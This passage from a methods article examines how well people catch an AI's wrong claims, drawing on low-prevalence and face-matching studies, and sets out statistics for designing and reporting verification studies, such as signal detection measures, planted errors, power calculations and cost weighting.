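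This is good independent evidence that accuracy depends on the base rate as the formula predicts. It is weaker evidence that behaviour stays exactly the same, because a small change in how readily people believe others would bend the line only slightly, and a few hundred noisy judgements might be too few to detect the bend.

### Rare targets in visual search

In other tasks, people clearly do change. In a visual search experiment, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and say whether it is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic result by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, this *low-prevalence effect* can also affect trained radiologists and airport screeners,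 and has proved hard to reduce.

When someone checks an AI's answers, the targets are wrong claims, and missing one means accepting it. If the effect also occurs in this task, F will rise as the AI's errors become rarer.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 40 to 60% of trials to one with targets in 1 to 30%, most often between 2 and 5%. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one. Their threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, measured against the spread between participants, but there was no reliable change in d′. The 1.8 figure is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. The researchers also had usable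 data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

A shift like this could make a checker look better. If d′ stays the same, going from 7% to 30% misses means moving the threshold by 0.95 on the scale used for d′ and c. Applied to the film participant and an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same shift gives these results per 1,000 claims:

| | Correct claims accepted | Errors caught | Accuracy | Precision |
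|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold as in the balanced study | 770 of 950 | 17 of 50 | 79% | 95.9% |
| Threshold for yes lowered by 0.95 | 918 of 950 | 4 of 50 | 92% | 95.3% |
| Always-agree user | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 95% | 95.0% |

This is only an illustration, since Wolfe and colleagues' targets were rarer than the errors here and their task was different. But a team tracking its reviewers' accuracy could see it rise by 13 points while the share of errors they caught fell from a third to less than a tenth.

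Feedback seems to matter a great deal. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. With rare targets, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Without feedback, some categorisation experiments show the opposite effect, *prevalence-induced concept change*. As one category becomes rarer, people stretch it to include borderline cases they previously left out. Someone checking an increasingly reliable AI might similarly start to call harmless imprecision an error, which would lower her recall.

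Which of these happens may therefore depend on whether the checker finds out about her mistakes. A programmer whose code crashes learns at once that she accepted a bad suggestion, while someone who copies a wrong date into a report may never find out. Caruso and colleagues caution that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how large the effect is where feedback is scarce.

Adding more checkers doesn't necessarily help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators labelled images in blocks where between 10% and 90% were positive, and the prevalence effect appeared in groups as well as individuals. Combining up to seven judgements per image usually reduced errors, but in one study it led to more misses when only 10% of the images were positive. This happens when the average person is usually wrong about the rare cases, because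 a majority vote then makes the mistake more likely. The film participants were in that position. If each person accepted 65.6% of wrong claims and made mistakes independently, a majority of three would accept 73% and a majority of seven would accept 81%.

### Matching faces with an AI's help

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested how people match faces with an AI's help when mismatches are rare. This is the situation at a border, where nearly everyone carries their own passport. Participants saw two photographs and a face-recognition model's prediction, then decided whether the photographs showed the same man. In the second of three experiments, 78 people judged three blocks of 40 pairs in which 50%, 10% or 5% were mismatches. The researchers gave them no feedback and didn't tell them the proportions.

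Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the blocks. People showed little or no bias in the balanced block but leaned considerably towards "match" in the other two.

The lack of a difference in accuracy is weak evidence that people coped equally well. The 10% block had only four mismatched pairs and the 5% block only two, and the researchers couldn't rotate pairs between blocks, so one unusually hard pair could distort a result. People were worse at judging mismatches than matches throughout. This gap, measured in odds, was about four times as large in the 10% block as in the balanced one, but the difference just missed significance (p = 0.053). For the 5% block, the data are compatible with a gap four times as large as in the balanced block or one-eighth as large.

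Accuracy also hides the bias here. The AI was wrong on three pairs in every block, so its accuracy was 92.5%. In the 5% block, someone who answered "match" every time would have scored 95%, higher than the AI. In that block, 29 participants outperformed the AI, compared with 13 in the balanced block, and their bias towards "match" may partly explain this.

The experiment varied how often one of the two answers was right, but the AI made three mistakes in every block. Visual search experiments without an AI also varied how often one answer was right. Both lines of research suggest that people lean towards the answer that is usually right, without clear evidence that they get worse at telling the two kinds of case apart. When an AI is nearly always right, the usual answer for someone checking it is "yes, the AI is right", but neither set of experiments tested this situation directly.

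Kokje and colleagues describe two earlier face-matching studies that come closer. Carragher and Hancock (2023) found that people relied more on a more accurate AI even when they hadn't been told how accurate it was. In an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann (2018), people first completed a round in which all the predictions were accurate and they received feedback on their own performance. Afterwards they relied on the AI more and made more mistakes when it was wrong. Similarly, the students studied by Jones and colleagues were most likely to accept a wrong answer after feedback had shown that the assistant was right four times in a row.

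An AI's stated accuracy may influence people less than the accuracy they observe. In their first experiment, Kokje and colleagues told participants that the AI was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. It was about 93% accurate in every case. People told 95% seemed to follow wrong predictions a little more often than people told 70%, but the difference was not significant, and only 14 of the 192 pairs came with a wrong prediction. On those 14 pairs, people did worse than they did with no AI.

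### When the AI's mistakes lean one way

A better AI may also make different kinds of mistakes, which could be easier or harder to notice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) changed the kind of mistake while keeping the number constant. Forty-six people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their answer. One AI had learned from equal numbers of each disease. The other had *class imbalance* in its training data, about 90% of which were dengue cases. It was right on 95.0% of those cases but only 73.2% of the test cases.

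Participants saw 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each AI. RAIR was 55% with the balanced AI and 12% with the imbalanced one, while RSR was 58% and 75% respectively. People rarely let the imbalanced AI correct their mistakes, but it also misled them less often.

von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the AI's one-sided errors and stopped listening to it. There is another possible reason. The researchers had told participants that dengue was very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases, so anyone who took this seriously would have resisted a stream of dengue diagnoses, including the right ones.

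The study also looked at *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to underweight how common something is. In a well-known example, a mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, but only 1% of the women screened have cancer. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, and even doctors often guess far higher. Because wrong claims are also rare, most of the claims the film participant rejects are correct.

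Participants took some account of base rates. Before seeing any advice, they chose dengue less often than a cold, though they chose influenza about as often as a cold. Compared with the balanced AI's advice, the imbalanced AI's advice doubled their odds of choosing dengue over a cold. As the trials went on, they also chose dengue more often in their first answers, before seeing the AI's. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the AI's bias and the human bias reinforcing each other. However, the patients in the test didn't follow the frequencies participants had been told, and dengue was much more common among them than in Europe, so more dengue answers don't necessarily mean more wrong answers.

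Both AIs were right on half the cases shown, so the differences can't come from how often they erred. H and F measured with one AI may therefore not apply to another, even if the two are equally accurate.

### When agreeing is the right policy

Like Guo and colleagues, Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object to *outcome-graded reliance*, which judges reliance by whether the AI's advice turned out to be right. They prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, in which accepting the advice is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person.

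Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, she has made a sensible choice, even if this is the one case in 100,000 that the AI gets wrong. Judging reliance by its outcome can also give opposite verdicts on identical decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with the same details and the same AI prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so trusting the AI would count as appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart.

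The objection applies to the film participant too. With the AI that is right 95% of the time, she rejects 180 correct claims to catch 17 errors. She would make fewer mistakes by accepting every claim. Her rejections are worthwhile only if accepting a wrong claim is more than about ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one. Adopting a lower threshold when errors are rare can therefore be reasonable, and a low catch rate doesn't prove that someone is lazy or gullible.

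Always agreeing is the best policy for a user who knows only that the AI is more reliable than she is, but it doesn't show that she adds any checking. The result is exactly what the AI would have produced without her. Fok and Weld similarly note that deferring to the AI because of its past performance can't make the pair better than the AI alone. They also doubt that a person provides meaningful oversight if explanations merely lead her to trust the AI blindly.

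A person can improve on the AI only with information about the particular case. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually right but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. Someone might also know that an AI rarely errs when it answers yes, and examine only its no answers. Or the AI might supply something that is easy to check, such as a path through a maze, which takes less time to check for wall crossings than to find.

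Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people outperform the AI only when they let people check its answer. Of the 29 experimental results they list, five had explanations that allowed this, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. They also did better together in three other results, but there the AI's answer and confidence were enough without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as checkable.

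Whether the policy or the checking matters more depends on why a person is reviewing the AI's answers. If the only aim is to get as many right answers as possible, and the AI is far better than its reviewers, removing the reviewers may be best. But if an organisation has promised that a person will catch the AI's mistakes, it needs to know what share of them the person catches, even if each yes was sensible. A small error rate can still affect many people. Kokje and colleagues calculate that mistakes on 2% of international passengers at Heathrow would affect about 4,700 people a day.

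A person with weak discrimination can still contribute if the team rechecks the claims she doubts instead of rejecting them. The 198 claims that the film participant doubts contain 17 of the AI's 50 errors, whereas 198 claims picked at random would contain about ten. If a specialist rechecked the claims she doubts and made no mistakes, the team would lose no correct claims and fix about seven more errors than with random checks. The user who always agrees would give the specialist nothing to recheck.

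## Designing, analysing and reporting a verification study

To measure what share of an AI's mistakes people catch, an experimenter has to show them mistakes. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a person has to judge about 1,000 ordinary claims to see 50 wrong ones. At 45 seconds each, the average in the 2021 film study, this takes 12.5 hours. In a balanced set, where half the claims are wrong, the person sees 50 wrong ones in 100 claims, which takes 75 minutes.

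### Choosing the mix of claims

A balanced set is therefore an efficient way to measure error-catching. Suppose someone accepts 81% of correct claims and 65.6% of wrong ones, as the average participant did with the film study's baseline interface, and judges 100 claims. If half the claims are wrong, the estimate of H − F has a *standard error* (the typical size of its chance error) of about 9 points. If only five are wrong, the standard error is about 22 points, larger than the true difference of 15 points.

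Palod and colleagues chose a balanced set for another reason. When an AI is nearly always right, people who trust every answer are nearly always right too, so every kind of explanation seems to work well.

A realistic set is better for measuring what people do in ordinary use, because they may become more willing to agree when errors are rare. An experimenter can compare interfaces on a balanced set, then have people use the best interface on a long run of ordinary claims. If the person above kept the same H and F with an AI that was right 95% of the time, her yes-rate would be about 80%. A yes-rate of 96% would mean that her behaviour had changed, and the experimenter could notice this without checking any claims.

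The mix also matters within any subgroups the experimenter wants to compare. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with an overall verdict from GPT-5.1. Some participants also saw two separate verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time both when the separate verdicts agreed and when they disagreed.

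Agreement between the two verdicts was therefore no evidence of whether the AI was right, but participants treated it as confirmation. On listings where the verdicts agreed, displaying them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the catch rate from 37.5% to 25.0%. Greater trust in agreement might have been sensible if the base rates had not been equal. Disagreement can be a real warning sign in other systems, but this experiment can't show whether people would learn to use it.

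### Planting known errors

Planting wrong claims in real work is a compromise between the two kinds of set. The photo company could add 20 wrong labels to every 1,000 real ones that its reviewers check. After 2,500 real labels, the reviewers would have judged 50 planted errors, and the company could calculate their catch rate on the planted errors without knowing which real labels were correct.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose the reviewers catch 12 of the 20 planted errors, or 60%, along with 30 real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to spot, those 30 are about 60% of the real errors, so there were about 50 real errors and the reviewers missed about 20.

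This estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than the AI's own, like a picture of a dog labelled "Anna", which everyone would reject. Irons and colleagues avoided absurd errors by asking a language model for plausible wrong answers, but these may still differ from the mistakes an AI makes by itself. The AI's own past errors are a better source, such as pictures of the sister that it labelled "Anna" before someone looked at the back of the print. Planted claims also need the same confidence values and explanations as real ones, or reviewers could recognise them.

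Planting errors can also change how reviewers behave. Twenty planted errors per 1,000 labels raise the error rate only from 5% to 6.9%, but 50 would nearly double it. Reviewers who know about the planted errors may check more carefully, and telling them which ones they missed may make them more careful still. If the company plants errors permanently, this extra care is part of the system it is measuring, but if it stops after a month, the catch rate may fall. Before the labels reach a customer's album, the company also has to remove every planted error that reviewers accepted.

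### How many judgements are enough

With five wrong claims per person, as in each sequence of the film study, a person's measured F can only be a multiple of 20%. If their true F is 65.6%, the standard error of that measurement is 21 points. To estimate one person's F to within ten points with 95% confidence, an experimenter needs almost 90 wrong claims. Short tests are therefore much better for comparing groups than for judging individuals.

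For a group, the standard error of a percentage *p* based on *n* independent judgements is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people given two-sided explanations were right in 60.4% of 192 judgements, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points. People given no explanation were right in 53.8% of 184, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The standard error of the difference comes from squaring these two, adding them and taking the square root:

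$$\sqrt{3.5^2 + 3.7^2} \approx 5.1 \text{ points}$$

The observed gap was 6.6 points, with a 95% interval of −3 to +17 points (about two standard errors either way). The explanations could therefore have improved accuracy a great deal or slightly reduced it. Differences in F are even less certain because only half the answers were wrong. F was 6.4 points lower with two-sided explanations than with none, with a standard error of 7.3 points.

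A study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the usual target, when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. A study of this size could therefore reliably detect only a gap of about 14 points or more. Detecting a gap of 6.6 points would take about 880 judgements per condition, or 110 people judging eight answers each. The car study had 60 people judging 16 listings each, or 960 judgements per condition, and its researchers calculated that they could detect a difference of 5.93 points between two conditions.

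These standard errors are correct only if the judgements are independent, but each person makes several. If people differ in ability, eight judgements by one person contain less information than one judgement from each of eight people. The usual correction multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person. With eight judgements per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the standard error of 5.1 points rises to 5.9.

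The correction may be small for accuracy and larger for H and F. In the car study, participants' accuracies had a standard deviation of 11.5 points. If every participant had a 64% chance of getting each of 16 judgements right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points, so there was no sign that some participants were more accurate than others. But people can be equally accurate and still differ in how readily they say yes. On a balanced set, someone whose H and F both rise by ten points has the same accuracy as before.

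### Too few claims

Adding participants doesn't help if the experiment has too few different claims. In the car study, participants caught 46.5% of wrong verdicts when the photographs and specifications led to different verdicts, and 31.2% when they led to the same one. Each figure comes from about 480 judgements. If those judgements were independent, the 15-point difference would have a standard error of about 3 points and be far too large to be due to chance.

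But the 480 judgements in each group concerned only eight listings. When the researchers compared listings instead of judgements, the standard error was about 8 points and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.086). One or two unusually deceptive cars could have produced much of the difference.

This problem is smaller when the experimenter compares interfaces using the same claims, because a hard claim is then hard with every interface. It doesn't disappear, since an interface might help with these particular claims and not with others. The study by Palod and colleagues uses both shared and random problems. The shared problems make the comparison between conditions fairer, and the random ones make the results less dependent on a few hand-picked problems.

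### A regression that separates bias from discrimination

Once the answers are in, a *mixed-effects probit regression* can estimate bias and discrimination from every individual decision. Let *C* be +0.5 for a correct claim and −0.5 for a wrong one, and let *I* be 0 for the old interface and 1 for the new one. The model is

$$z(\text{probability of yes}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 I + \beta_3 (C \times I) + \text{person} + \text{item}$$

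where *z* is the same function as in the formula for d′. The last column of the table shows the values implied by the average H and F in the film study, comparing the baseline with both aids:

| Coefficient | Meaning | Film study |
|---|---|---|
| β<sub>0</sub> | Leaning towards yes with the old interface (−*c*) | 0.64 |
| β<sub>1</sub> | Discrimination with the old interface (d′) | 0.48 |
| β<sub>2</sub> | Change in the leaning towards yes | −0.05 |
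| β<sub>3</sub> | Change in discrimination | +0.26 |

β<sub>2</sub> moves acceptance of correct and wrong claims in the same direction, so it represents a change in bias. β<sub>3</sub> moves them apart, so it represents a change in discrimination. For a correct claim with both aids, the coefficients give 0.64 + 0.24 − 0.05 + 0.13 = 0.96, which corresponds to an acceptance rate of 83%. For a wrong claim, the signs of the second and fourth terms change and the total is 0.22, or 59%.

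The person term lets some people say yes more readily than others. The item term lets some claims draw a yes more readily than others, because a wrong claim may be very convincing and a correct one may look doubtful. A fuller model also lets discrimination vary between people. Such models can be too complicated for the data. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception, includes these extra terms only where the software can fit them without warnings.

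The values chosen for *C* change what the intercept and β<sub>2</sub> mean. *The Modified Imitation Game*, in which judges tried to identify people pretending to have knowledge they lacked, uses −0.5 and +0.5, as above. *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information*, which tested when people expect antibiotics, uses 0 and 1. With 0 and 1, the intercept describes only the cases coded 0, here the wrong claims, and β<sub>2</sub> is the change in z(F). For the film study, β<sub>2</sub> would be −0.18 instead of −0.05. A reader who mistook this for the change in *c* would think the aids had made people much warier, when they mostly made people better at telling right claims from wrong ones.

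If participants also rate their confidence, an *ordinal* probit regression can model the ratings. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* uses this method for three levels of certainty about spelling, with a threshold between each pair of neighbouring levels. If the thresholds differ between groups, the groups use different standards. An interaction between group and correct spelling means that the groups differ in how well they tell correct spellings from incorrect ones.

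### Why the regression handles difficulty better

In the car study, the researchers used a similar model with a logistic curve instead of a bell curve. They found that listings differed widely in difficulty. People would be right about 40% of the time on a listing one standard deviation harder than average and about 80% on one that was one standard deviation easier.

Unlike min-max scaling, the regression uses all the decisions to estimate how much films vary, and it keeps the effect of the interface on a fixed scale. A d′ of zero still means people can't tell correct claims from wrong ones. A group with nearly equal scores gets no extra weight, and neither a four-way tie nor a person who accepts everything causes a division by zero or an infinite value.

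Only four people judged each film, so the model's estimate for any single film would be rough. The model also assumes bell curves of equal width, as the simple version of d′ does.

Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, recommend such models for research on lying. They argue that analysing average accuracy ignores important sources of variation and can confuse bias with the ability to detect lies. Vuorre and Zloteanu (2023), in *A tutorial for deception detection analysis*, provide R code for fitting the models. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* uses the same approach to combine studies in which people judged whether headlines were true.

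The regression won't always change the conclusion about who judges best. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalyses 14 experiments with 32,776 judgements and reports that accuracy and sensitivity (the ability that d′ measures) were almost perfectly correlated. This isn't surprising, because deception studies commonly use equal numbers of truths and lies, and accuracy on a balanced set depends mainly on sensitivity unless people are strongly biased. But different analyses of the same data led to inconsistent findings, which is a good reason to choose the analysis before seeing the results.

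### Testing several measures at once

In the 2021 film study, Qu and colleagues tested the effect of the interface separately on each of their five measures. Five independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would have a 23% risk of at least one false alarm. These tests aren't independent, so the risk is lower, but still above 5%. The researchers corrected for the number of interface pairs they compared within each measure, but not for the number of measures.

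Their main results remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by five gives 1%, and the four significant effects of the interface all had p-values below 0.5%. The greater danger is counting the same evidence several times. On a balanced set, a sequence's accuracy and yes-rate determine its recall and precision, and normalised accuracy is a rescaling of accuracy, so improvements in accuracy, normalised accuracy and precision are not three independent signs that an interface works. Two tests chosen in advance, one for the change in bias and one for the change in discrimination, would cover the main questions.

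Separate tests for correct and wrong claims can also mislead. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), which examines how the importance of a decision affects reliance on AI, fits one model to cases where the AI was right and another to cases where it was wrong. These models estimate the effects in each kind of case but don't test whether the effects differ. In the car study, written explanations significantly increased acceptance of correct verdicts, from 69.9% to 74.6%, but didn't significantly change the catch rate. The difference between these two effects wasn't significant, so the results don't show that explanations helped people accept only the right advice. An effect on correct verdicts was easier to detect because there were three times as many of them as wrong ones.

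A study with a "not sure" button also needs a rule for scoring those answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people judged whether their teammates were human, leaves "not sure" answers out of d′. Jain and colleagues counted similar answers as wrong in their fact-checking study. If people accept 60 of 100 correct claims, reject 20 and are unsure about 20, the hit rate H is 75% if "not sure" answers are left out and 60% if they count as not accepting the claim.

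### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. To weigh them differently, let *K*<sub>A</sub> be the cost of accepting a wrong claim and *K*<sub>R</sub> the cost of rejecting a correct one. The expected cost per claim is

$$(1-\pi)\,F\,K_A + \pi\,(1-H)\,K_R$$

If both costs are 1, this is the share of decisions that are mistakes, 1 − A. Suppose instead that putting a picture of the sister in the album has a cost of 3 and leaving out a picture of Anna has a cost of 1. The owner of the photo app, with π = 0.6, H = 0.833 and F = 0.625, has an expected cost of 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.85 per picture. Accepting everything would cost 1.20, and rejecting everything would cost 0.60. She would therefore do better to reject all the app's suggestions than to check them as she does now.

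The same formula can compare two interfaces. Suppose one leads people to accept fewer wrong claims but also fewer correct ones. It is the cheaper of the two if

$$\frac{K_A}{K_R} > \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{difference in } H}{\text{difference in } F}$$

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people with two-sided explanations accepted 8.3 points fewer correct answers than people with reasoning traces, and also 8.3 points fewer wrong ones. The two differences are the same because the conditions tied on accuracy with a balanced set. They cancel, which leaves a break-even cost ratio of π/(1 − π):

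| AI is right | Fewer wrong answers accepted per 1,000 | More correct answers rejected per 1,000 | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 42 | 42 | 1 |
| 80% | 17 | 67 | 4 |
| 95% | 4 | 79 | 19 |

With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the two-sided explanation is better only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 19 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. These figures assume that people would treat a better AI's answers the same way as they treated this one's. They also rest on a difference of only eight acceptances out of 96 for each kind of answer, which could easily be due to chance.

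The break-even ratio can be lower than this, even for a reliable AI. In the study of extracted details, people with the full article accepted correct answers about 7 percentage points less often than people with a language model's explanation, and wrong answers about 33 points less often. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the full article is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is more than about four times as bad as rejecting a correct one. This calculation leaves out the extra time people needed to read the article, which an organisation could also count against the full article.

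Participants' pay should reflect how much each kind of mistake matters to the experimenter. Palod and colleagues reminded participants that any wrong judgement would cost them 25 cents of their bonus, so they lost the same amount for accepting a wrong answer as for rejecting a correct one. The study also reported an F0.5 score, which penalises wrong acceptances more heavily. If the pay had done the same, participants might have said yes less often.

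### What to report

The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes the measures of reliance as fragmented and calls for researchers to agree on common ones. If a paper reports the items below, readers can calculate most of the measures it leaves out. The examples are for the two-sided explanations, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

- The four counts: people accepted 65 correct answers and rejected 31, and accepted 45 wrong answers and rejected 51.
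- The base rate, and what participants knew about it: 50% of the answers were correct.
- H and F with intervals: H was 67.7% (95% interval about 58 to 77%) and F was 46.9% (about 37 to 57%). The intervals should be wider if judgements by the same person are correlated.
- The yes-rate: 57.3%.
- Accuracy beside the score of the always-agree user: 60.4% and 50%.
- The spread across people, such as a plot of each person's H and F. Group totals can't show whether everyone caught about half the errors or half the people caught nearly all of them.
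- The formula for any normalised score, what its 0 and 1 represent, and the ordinary accuracy beside it.
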